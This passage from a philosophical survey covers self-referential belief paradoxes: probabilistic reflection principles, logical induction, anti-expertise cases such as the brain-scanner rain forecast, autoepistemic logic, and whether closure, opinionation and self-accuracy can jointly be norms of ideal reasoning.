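An agent that followed this advice would have more accurate probabilities overall, but it would get them by adopting a doubt for which it has no evidence. This counts more against the standard than against coherence. It also casts doubt on the rule that an agent should ask whether a sentence would be true if the agent believed it, since the standard applies the same idea to probabilities. Caie's dissertation had considered that rule as a way to develop Conee's view, but concluded that it does not solve the paradox.

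Bowen (2021) weakens coherence in a different way. He argues that a rational agent can suspend judgement about a sentence like λ, and that we should represent this by imprecise credences, a range of probabilities instead of a single number. One can then construct a new problematic sentence about suspended judgement itself, and Bowen proposes that a rational agent can respond to it with indeterminate attitudes. Caie's dissertation uses indeterminacy from the start, and shows that coherence and exact self-knowledge are compatible in the weaker logics if it can be indeterminate what the agent's probability is.

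### Certainty within intervals

Another option is to keep coherence and classical logic and let the agent be slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Caie's dissertation describes an agent that is certain only that its probability lies within 0.05 of the correct figure and treats all values in that range as equally likely.

Suppose that *x* is this agent's probability for λ and lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The range it considers runs from *x* − 0.05 to *x* + 0.05, and the part of it below one half has length 0.55 − *x*. The range is 0.1 wide, so the agent's probability that P(λ) is below one half is 10(0.55 − *x*). By coherence this must equal *x*:

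*x* = 5.5 − 10*x*, so *x* = ½.

The agent can therefore give λ probability one half without contradiction. In Caie's example, which uses 0.9 in place of one half, the coherent probability for λ is 9.5/11, or about 0.86. He also explains why a coherent probability exists. With exact self-knowledge, the agent's confidence that its probability for λ is above 0.9 jumps from 0 to 1 as that probability passes 0.9, skipping the value that coherence requires. If its confidence rises continuously instead, it must pass through that value.

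Caie is not satisfied with this repair. To solve the problem, we would have to say that the more exact kind of self-knowledge is impossible or irrational, and he sees no good reason to say either. It would be strange if an agent became irrational by knowing its own mind more exactly.

A 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", reduces the uncertainty almost to nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also worked on the Löbian obstacle. The draft replaces exact certainty with a reflection principle, which applies to every sentence X and all fractions *a* and *b*:

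if *a* < P(X) < *b*, then the agent is certain that *a* < P(X) < *b*.

If P(X) is 0.3, the agent is certain that P(X) is between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.299999 and 0.300001, but it need not be certain that P(X) is exactly 0.3. Any error it makes about P(X) is smaller than every positive fraction.

The principle requires the probability of λ to be ½. If P(λ) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(λ) was between 0.3 and 0.5, and so certain of λ, which would make P(λ) equal to 1. If P(λ) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that P(λ) was between 0.5 and 0.7, and so certain that λ was false, which would make P(λ) equal to 0. The same reasoning excludes every other value except ½, where it does not apply because no interval that contains ½ lies entirely above or below it.

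The agent's view of λ is still peculiar. It gives probability one half to "P(λ) is below one half", because this is equivalent to λ. But it gives probability 0 to "P(λ) is below 0.49", to "P(λ) is below 0.499", and to every other sentence of the form "P(λ) is below r", where r is a fraction less than one half.

The agent also cannot be certain that it satisfies the principle and is coherent. If it were certain, it could reason that if P(λ) were below one half, it would be certain of this and hence of λ, so P(λ) would be 1, a contradiction. It would conclude that P(λ) is not below one half, and therefore that λ is false. P(λ) would then be 0, and by the reflection principle the agent would be certain that P(λ) is below one half, contradicting its earlier conclusion. The agent can still be coherent and satisfy the principle as long as it is not certain that it does both, just as other agents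 that stay consistent around β can have a virtue as long as they are not certain that they have it.

### What becomes of β

The reflection principle is consistent with the original theorem. Suppose believing a sentence means giving it probability 1. Then β is equivalent to "my probability for β is not 1". If P(β) were 0.8, the reflection principle would make the agent certain that P(β) is below 0.9, and so certain of β, which contradicts P(β) being 0.8. The same holds for every value below 1, so P(β) must be 1. The agent therefore believes β and, since it is coherent, also believes that it does not believe β. This second belief is false, as the theorem implies for a closed agent with a view on β.

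The principle limits the size of the error. The agent is certain that its probability for β is above 0.999999 but below 1, when in fact it is 1. Its estimate of its own confidence is off by less than 0.000001, but it is still wrong about whether it believes β.

If believing a sentence means giving it a probability above 0.9, an agent can avoid the error by not being opinionated. Let β′ be equivalent to "my probability for β′ is not above 0.9". By the same argument as for λ, the agent's probability for β′ is exactly 0.9, so it does not believe β′. Its probability for "I do not believe β′" is also 0.9, and its probability for "I believe β′" is 0.1. Neither is above 0.9, so the agent has no view on whether it believes β′.

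So probabilities let an agent fail accuracy or opinionation by only a very small amount, but they don't let it meet all three conditions. Someone who cares about degrees of confidence for their own sake may reasonably regard this as a solution, since an agent that misjudges its own confidence by less than any fraction has lost nothing useful. But anyone who wants an ideal reasoner to know what it believes will see the same failure as before.

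### Why such probabilities exist

So far we have assumed that some coherent probabilities satisfy the reflection principle for every sentence at once. Christiano and his co-authors proved that such probabilities exist, using a version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

A coherent assignment of probabilities Q is a correction of a coherent assignment P if Q gives probability 1 to every true claim of the form "P(X) is between *a* and *b*". If P is a correction of itself, it satisfies the reflection principle.

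If P(λ) is below one half, every correction of P gives λ probability 1. If P(λ) is above one half, every correction gives λ probability 0. If P(λ) is exactly one half, the true claims about intervals do not settle whether it is below one half, so corrections can give λ any probability from 0 to 1. For λ alone, we can draw this as a graph with P(λ) along the bottom and the corrected value up the side. The line runs along the top until it reaches one half, drops vertically to the bottom, and continues there. It meets the diagonal, where the two values are equal, at one half. If corrections had to give probability 1 to the exact values of P, the line would have no vertical part and would never meet the diagonal.

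Kakutani's theorem does the same for infinitely many sentences. It requires the coherent assignments to form a suitable space, which they do, and it requires three things of corrections:

1. Every P has at least one correction. We can interpret "my probability" as referring to P, and give probability 1 to whatever is then true and 0 to whatever is false.
2. The average of two corrections of P is also a correction of P, because the average of 1 and 1 is 1.
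3. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and their corrections approach Q, then Q is a correction of P.

The third requirement is why the intervals exclude their endpoints. If P(X) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then assignments close enough to P also give X a probability strictly between *a* and *b*. Their corrections therefore give probability 1 to the claim that X's probability lies in that interval, and so does Q. With exact values the requirement would fail, since a sequence of probabilities can approach one half without equalling it. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some assignment is a correction of itself.

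The proof gives no method for finding this assignment, and no program can compute it. The agent gives probability 1 to every sentence provable in arithmetic and 0 to every sentence disprovable in it. A program that computed the agent's probabilities, even roughly, could separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

### Logical induction

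An agent that runs as a computer program has to form its views before it has worked out all their consequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such an agent, called a logical inductor, which revises its probabilities every day. Coherence would require it to be at least as sure of any truth about the digits of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Instead, it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit of π is a 7, until it can work out the answer.

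Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in X costs P(X) dollars and is worth $1 if X is true. A separate process proves more and more theorems. Traders buy and sell shares, each following a strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This standard is weaker than the one in the older betting argument, where an agent counts as irrational if anyone could exploit it, even someone who knows a theorem that the agent has not yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the weaker standard.

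Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that such an agent's probability for each sentence converges, since a trader could otherwise keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. The limiting probabilities are coherent. On any particular day, however, the agent has considered only finitely many sentences and gives all the others probability 0, including most theorems.

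The introspection theorem in *Logical Induction* describes the agent's beliefs on a given day about its own probabilities that day. It applies to any sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a fast program can write out, and to a range such as 0.3 to 0.4. If the agent's probability for the day's sentence is inside the range by more than a small margin, the agent is nearly certain that the probability is in the range. If the probability is outside the range by more than that margin, the agent is nearly certain that it is not. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink to zero as the days pass.

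The theorem does not cover probabilities very close to the edge of the range, where those of self-referential sentences end up. For each day *n*, let λₙ be equivalent to "on day *n*, my probability for λₙ is below one half". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent's probability for λₙ approaches one half as *n* grows. If it stayed at 0.4, each λₙ would be true, and a trader could buy a share for 40 cents every day and collect $1 once λₙ was proved. If it stayed at 0.6, each λₙ would be false, and the trader could sell worthless shares for 60 cents.

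This strategy stops working when the price is very close to one half, because the amount a trader buys or sells has to change continuously with the price. A trader can't buy a full share at 0.4999 and sell one at 0.5. If it switches from buying to selling, it must do nothing at some price in between, and the agent can set its price there. Like the missing endpoints in the reflection principle, this restriction prevents anyone from responding to the exact point at which λ changes from true to false.

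If the agent's probability for λₙ is 0.4998 on some day, then λₙ is true, but the agent is only about 50% confident that its probability is below one half. It can still be nearly certain that the probability is between 0.49 and 0.51. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such agents avoid the paradoxes of self-reference because their beliefs are probabilistic. That is only part of the explanation. Even a coherent agent with probabilistic beliefs can't know its own probabilities exactly, so it also has to tolerate small errors about itself.

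These guarantees concern the long run, so the agent may be badly wrong about itself on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that they have only poor bounds on how quickly its good properties appear.

If the agent reasons from true axioms that include basic arithmetic, the probabilities it approaches in the long run do not combine logical omniscience with near-perfect self-knowledge. Arithmetic can express claims about these final probabilities, because a program computes each day's figures. Suppose the final probabilities satisfied the reflection principle about themselves. Then whenever the final probability of X was below 1, it would be below some fraction less than 1, and the agent would end up certain of that. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the agent ends up certain only of what its axioms prove. We could therefore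 find out whether the axioms prove X by waiting for either a proof of X or a proof that its final probability is below some such fraction. This is impossible, because no program can decide for every sentence whether the axioms prove it.

The logical inductor thus comes close to knowing its own degrees of belief only while it still misses many consequences of what it believes. In the limit it misses none of them, but for some sentences it is not certain even roughly how confident it is.

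## What divides the positions

Responses to the theorem differ on whether the agent has to accept the biconditional about β, what it means to call a reasoner ideal, and whether an ideal reasoner needs a view on every question about itself.

### A forecast that depends on what you believe

The same conflict can arise without self-reference. Suppose Ann is wearing a brain scanner that has never been wrong about anyone's beliefs. The scanner controls a cloud-seeding plane, and its screen reads, "It will rain at noon if and only if you do not believe that it will." Ann has watched the equipment work on hundreds of other people, so she accepts the message. With R for "it will rain at noon", she believes

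R ↔ ¬BR.

If Ann believes all the consequences of her beliefs and has a view on whether she believes R, she is wrong about herself, for the same reason as the superstitious football fan. For example, if she decides she does not believe R, she infers R and so believes it.

The fan had no good reason for her biconditional and could drop it, but Ann has excellent evidence for hers. R is also an ordinary sentence about the weather, so we cannot exclude it from the language as we can exclude β. Anyone who wants to keep all three conditions by restricting the language must therefore also argue that Ann should not believe the message.

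Ann's case is awkward for defenders of indeterminate belief, too. If the message is true and it is indeterminate whether Ann believes R, it is indeterminate whether it will rain. But the street will be either wet or dry at noon, even if β has no definite truth value. So they also need a reason for Ann to reject the message.

Earl Conee described a similar case in 1982. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives a version in which a neurologist studies a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. She watches many trials and becomes extremely confident that the device works. Then someone puts it on her head and switches it on. Christensen says it is not clear what should happen to her beliefs about her own brain.

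### Refusing the evidence

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) argue for rejecting such evidence. They distinguish learning that you are unreliable about a subject, meaning that your opinions are a poor guide to the truth, from learning that you are anti-reliable, meaning that your opinions tend to be wrong. Other people can profit by betting against an anti-reliable forecaster. She cannot, because if she reversed her forecasts, the reversed forecasts would be her opinions.

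Egan and Elga prove limits on how far a person can reasonably think she is mistaken about a subject. A simple case shows where such limits come from. Suppose Ann's probabilities are coherent and she knows exactly what they are. She counts as wrong about rain if she gives it more than one half and it stays dry, or less than one half and it rains. If she gives rain a probability of 0.8, she is wrong only if it stays dry, so her probability of being wrong is 0.2. If she gives it 0.3, her probability of being wrong is 0.3. Whatever probability she gives rain, her probability of being wrong is below one half, so she can never think she is probably wrong about it.

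The same reasoning applies to the scanner's message. Suppose that believing something means giving it a probability above 0.9, and let *x* be Ann's probability for R.

- If *x* is above 0.9, Ann is certain that she believes R. The message is then true only if it stays dry, so she gives it a probability of 1 − *x*, which is below 0.1.
- If *x* is 0.9 or less, Ann is certain that she does not believe R. The message is then true only if it rains, so she gives it a probability of *x*, which is at most 0.9.

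Ann can therefore come close to believing the message, but she cannot actually believe it.

Roy Sorensen argued in 1987 for refusing such evidence. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* illustrates his view with someone who can see and feel the rain while a brain scanner with a superb record indicates that she does not believe it is raining. According to Sorensen, it is always more rational for her to conclude that she is hallucinating or that the scanner is broken than to believe "It is raining and I do not believe it". He allows that evidence could make someone more suspicious that she is an anti-expert, as in the calculation above. He goes no further because we already make drastic changes to our other beliefs to avoid accepting a contradiction, so he thinks we may do the same to avoid a position that we cannot consistently accept.

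This comparison is weak. A contradiction cannot be true, so any evidence for it must be misleading. The message on Ann's screen may well be true, and her colleagues can believe it without difficulty. Ann's only reason to think the equipment fails on her is that she would be in trouble if it worked, and that is not evidence about the equipment. Christensen argues that even a cognitively perfect agent can receive misleading evidence that it has made a mistake, and that the agent should respect this evidence even though it is in fact perfect.

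The calculation also assumes that Ann knows her own probabilities exactly, the probabilistic counterpart of being opinionated and accurate. If she is certain of her probability for rain only to within 0.05, as in Caie's example, she can be certain of the message and give rain a probability of about 0.86. So if someone already thinks that an ideal reasoner can be wrong or undecided about itself, the calculation gives them no reason to refuse the message.

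Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, rejects Egan and Elga's conclusion for real people and describes cases in which they become more rational by believing they are anti-experts. These cases are compatible with the calculation, because real people don't have coherent probabilities or know exactly what their probabilities are. Whether the cases count against Egan and Elga therefore depends on whether their thesis is about real people or ideal agents.

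### When the equivalence is a theorem

Ann can reject the message by supposing that the scanner is broken, but an agent cannot reject the biconditional about β in this way, because a theorem of arithmetic does not depend on any instrument. A coherent agent that believes elementary arithmetic gives the biconditional a probability of 1, whereas Ann could give the message at most 0.9. An agent that refuses to believe the biconditional has therefore given up closure.

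Raleigh makes a similar point without mathematics. Consider the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind, including that thought. Suppose Selma is wondering whether to accept it. Let M be her present state with that one belief added. If she does not accept the thought, she is not in M, so what she would have accepted is true. If she accepts it, she is in M, and it is false. She can work this out by reflection alone. Changing her mind about something else first would not help, because the same problem would arise with a new thought about her new state.

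Raleigh thinks this example is better than Buridan's "You do not believe this sentence", because one can doubt whether Buridan's sentence expresses anything a person could believe. β isn't open to that doubt either, since it is a sentence of ordinary arithmetic with a belief predicate added.

Sorensen criticised Conee for letting a person suspend judgement on something that obviously follows from her own beliefs. Raleigh observes that Sorensen would be giving the same kind of advice if he told Selma to reject her conclusion. Someone who agrees with W.V. Quine that we may revise any belief, even one in logic, could still tell Selma to reject the conclusion. Raleigh finds this advice hard to justify, because we are no more sure that rational dilemmas are impossible than we are of basic logic.

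Refusing the evidence handles Ann's case but not β, and restricting the language handles only β. Someone who wants to keep closure, opinionation and accuracy therefore needs to do both, and even that fails if there is a single case in which distrusting the scanner would plainly be irrational.

### Autoepistemic logic

Computer scientists came across the same problem while modeling how people reason from partial information. *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, by Robert C. Moore (1983), not G.E. Moore, presented autoepistemic logic as a model of how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs. In an example from TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), someone is sure that she would know about a concert if one were taking place. She doesn't know of one, so she can conclude that there is none. If a friend then mentions a concert, she withdraws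 the conclusion.

The agent in this logic starts from some premises. Its beliefs form a stable expansion if they are exactly what follows from those premises together with "I believe X" for every sentence X it believes and "I do not believe X" for every sentence X it doesn't believe. Such beliefs are therefore closed and satisfy both introspection conditions.

With the premise *p* ↔ ¬B*p*, no consistent belief set meets these requirements:

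1. If the set contains *p*, it also contains B*p*, by positive introspection.
2. But *p* and the premise entail ¬B*p*, so the set contains ¬B*p* as well and is inconsistent.
3. If the set does not contain *p*, it contains ¬B*p*, by negative introspection.
4. But ¬B*p* and the premise entail *p*, so by closure the set does contain *p*.

The set of all sentences is not a stable expansion either. If an agent believed everything, its reports about its own beliefs would all have the form "I believe X". The premise and these reports would all be true if *p* were false and the agent did believe everything, so together they do not entail every sentence.

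Half of the premise, "if I do not believe *p*, then *p*", is enough on its own to prevent a stable expansion. A belief set without *p* fails for the same reason as before. An agent that believed *p* would be closed, consistent and right about itself, but its belief in *p* would have no support, because the premise gives a reason to believe *p* only if the agent does not already believe it. Autoepistemic logic therefore requires more of an ideal agent than KD45 does, because every belief must have support. Moore (1984), in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, acknowledges that it had been difficult to prove that any belief sets satisfied all the constraints, and offers a new semantics based on possible worlds.

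Designers of such systems deal with the problem in several ways. A program can search for stable expansions by trying every way of dividing the relevant sentences into those the agent believes and those it does not. If no division yields a stable expansion, the program reports this, and the designer can correct the premises. Designers can also arrange the premises in layers, so that a conclusion never depends on the agent's failure to believe that conclusion. This guarantees exactly one stable expansion, much as typed belief predicates avoid β. Other systems give *p* a third value, "undefined".

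Programmers deliberately use this conflict in logic programming, which relies on a closely related idea, to rule out unwanted solutions. If no other rule yields *p*, the rule "*p* if not *p*" leaves a program with no solution, and the rule "*p* if *q* and not *p*" eliminates every solution in which *q* holds.

A designer may discard a troublesome premise because she chose the premises. Ann did not choose what the scanner showed her, and nobody chooses the theorems of arithmetic, so neither Ann nor an agent that believes arithmetic can justify rejecting the biconditional this way.

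### What makes a reasoner ideal

Caie distinguishes three ways to understand doxastic logic. It may describe actual agents, describe idealised agents, or state norms that an agent must follow to be rational. The theorem means something different on each reading.

If doxastic logic describes actual agents, whether "ought" implies "can" is irrelevant. The theorem shows that nobody who can consider β and believes the biconditional satisfies all three conditions, so a theory that attributes all of them to such people is false. Closure has the best claim to being true of actual agents if Stalnaker and Lewis are right that it is part of the nature of belief. Caie also mentions Sydney Shoemaker's arguments that, at least in some cases, part of having a belief is believing that one has it.

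Timothy Williamson's arguments give a reason to doubt perfect introspection. Suppose a woman is convinced at dawn that she locked her front door, but her conviction fades so slowly that by noon she no longer believes it. Two further assumptions would together imply, falsely, that she still believes it at noon. The first is that whenever she believes it, she knows that she does. The second is that if she knows at one moment that she believes it, she still believes it a moment later. Many critics dispute the second assumption, but if we accept it, she must at some moment believe that she locked the door without knowing that she believes it. This does not show that she has a *false* belief about herself, but it makes perfect introspection a poor description of people, whether or not they have ever considered β.

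On the second reading, the theorist chooses which features to idealise. An ideal that no possible agent could satisfy is then a defect, because the model describes nothing. A physicist can study a frictionless surface even if none exists, but not a surface that both has and lacks friction. A theorist who wants β in the language must therefore choose at most two of the three conditions. Only her purpose favours one condition over another, and to change her mind, a critic must show that a different pair explains more.

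Robert Binkley analyzed the surprise test in 1968 without assuming opinionation, which would require the student to have a view on every question about his own beliefs. Binkley describes the student as an ideal reasoner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as someone who infers what he ought and no more than he ought. The student is consistent, believes every consequence of his beliefs, never forgets anything, and is aware that he is ideal. If he could also consider β, however, this awareness would threaten his consistency. By Löb's theorem, a closed agent with positive introspection that knows it has these traits cannot consistently believe that it is consistent.

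If the conditions are norms, they are not obviously defective just because nobody can meet them. Christensen, in his earlier paper on conflicting ideals, rejects the idea that rationality demands only what a person can do. When we call someone with paranoid delusions irrational, we do not imply that he can think more clearly. Christensen suggests that ideals may mark one end of a scale, as perfect efficiency does for cars. No car can be perfectly efficient, but more efficient cars are better, other things being equal.

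This comparison works for each condition separately, but not for all three together. The obstacle for a car is physics, whereas logic prevents an agent with β from meeting all three conditions. An agent that fully meets two of them can meet the third only by meeting another less well, and the advice to get closer to the ideal does not specify which condition matters more.

Someone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" may still keep all three norms, because an agent can meet each of them separately. The contradiction arises only if "it ought to be closed", "it ought to be opinionated" and "it ought to be accurate about itself" together imply that it ought to be all three at once. Conflicting promises raise a similar question in moral philosophy. A man who has promised to attend two weddings on the same afternoon arguably ought to attend each, though he cannot attend both. A philosopher who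 denies that separate obligations combine can say that an agent with β will break some norm of reason whatever it does. An opponent would have to show that it must be possible to follow all the norms of reason together, even if the same is not true of promises.

Accuracy is most plausibly a norm if belief aims at truth, because a false belief then fails however carefully the agent formed it. It is less plausibly a norm if the aim is to respond well to evidence, since evidence can mislead a careful agent. This is largely why Rieger can treat poor introspection as a factual mistake while Smithies treats it as a failure of ideal rationality. Those who share Smithies' view would have reason to reconsider if there were a case in which even an ideal reasoner ought to trust misleading evidence about its own beliefs, and those who share Rieger's would if someone proved that no such case is possible.

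Closure is attractive as a norm because the logical consequences of true beliefs are always true. But Christensen gives a reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on β. Suppose I have proved a theorem T and checked the proof several times. Let M be the claim that T is false and I believe it because I made a mistake. If I am rational, I give M at least a small probability, because I know that I sometimes make mistakes. M entails that T is false, so I cannot be completely certain of T, although coherence requires certainty about every logical truth. Christensen strengthens the case by imagining that a trusted colleague tells me someone has put a drug in my coffee that causes unnoticed reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it. It would be absurd to reply that my proof shows I am among the 1% who are unaffected.

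An agent that is certain of its own perfection will be wrong about something if its language contains β. Smullyan's first result was that a reasoner with closed beliefs that believes it is never wrong will believe β and also believe that it does not believe β. This is a problem for the answer that an ideal agent would be certain of its own perfection. Christensen reports that Jordan Howard Sobel attributes this kind of confidence to what he calls ideal intellects.

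Christensen's example shows that certainty about logic is not always rational. This is a better argument against requiring perfect coherence than against requiring an agent to draw simple conclusions. An agent that suspects a mistake in a long proof can reasonably stop believing the theorem, but the step from "I do not believe β" to β is so short that a small doubt about one's reasoning would not justify refusing it. A defender of closure can therefore accept Christensen's argument and still have no reason to accept Conee's exception for β. To persuade her, Conee's supporters would need a general rule for which short inferences an agent may refuse, and the rule would also have to cover sentences such as "β and 0 = 0".

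### Suspending judgement about oneself

Opinionation has the weakest connection to truth of the three conditions, because an agent with no view about a subject has no false beliefs about it.

Comparing belief with choice makes suspending judgement look attractive. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's example "Death in Damascus", which Raleigh retells, a man learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city weeks ago, using very reliable predictions of where the man would be. Whichever city the man chooses, he then has strong evidence that Death will be there, and he wishes he had chosen the other. The example gives him no third city, but a believer has the third option of suspending judgement. An agent that has to be opinionated about its own beliefs can't suspend judgement about them.

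Suspending judgement on β alone would not satisfy Sorensen. He objects to Conee's proposal on the grounds that a fully attentive ideal reasoner would automatically draw the obvious conclusion. A closed agent therefore also has to leave open whether it believes β.

Like the reasoner that believes the theorems of arithmetic, such an agent may then be unable to notice that it is undecided. Raleigh mentions a similar difficulty for the ancient Pyrrhonists, who apparently advised people to suspend judgement about everything. If they believed people ought to do this, they were not following their own advice.

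The best argument for opinionation is that views about one's own ignorance are useful. The woman who concluded that there was no concert relied on her belief that she did not know of one. The reasoner that believes exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic could never draw such a conclusion, since it has no beliefs of the form "I do not believe X". But the two-level reasoner could reason this way about every sentence that does not mention belief. An agent can therefore have nearly all the benefits of opinionation without forming a view on whether it believes β. Someone who values opinionation for its usefulness should accept this compromise unless a practical problem depends on one of the sentences left open.

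Ann's case is such a problem, because whether she should take an umbrella depends on what she believes. Suppose she is undecided whether she believes it will rain, and the scanner then shows a second message: "You do not believe that it will rain." If she accepts both messages, she infers that it will rain, and she is wrong about herself. To remain closed and accurate while still accepting the first message, she has to refuse a true report from a reliable instrument. This looks like the refusal that Sorensen, Egan and Elga recommend, applied to a different message.

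The first message, however, remains true whether or not Ann believes it, while the second becomes false if she accepts it and draws the consequence. She can therefore reject the second without giving up a truth she could have kept, which she can't do with the first. An outsider, such as Ann's friend, can accept both messages and predict the rain. Christensen notes that evidence about a person's own reasoning often affects that person differently from an outsider. If Ann learns that someone has drugged her, she should lose confidence in her answer to a logic puzzle, but her friend, who has all the same information, need not lose confidence in his.

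The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows two ideal reasoners with the same impersonal data to disagree, because each cannot believe certain truths about itself. A philosopher who accepts this can treat Ann's silence about her own beliefs as the correct response to her situation. A philosopher who agrees with Smithies that lacking a belief is always a reason to believe that one lacks it will say that Ann is ignoring evidence. Ann's defender could reply by showing that a reason loses its force if acting on it would destroy it. Ann's critic could try to show that the reason keeps its force even then, but would also have to accept that, for an agent that believes everything following from its beliefs, it is a reason to hold a belief that would be false if the agent held it.
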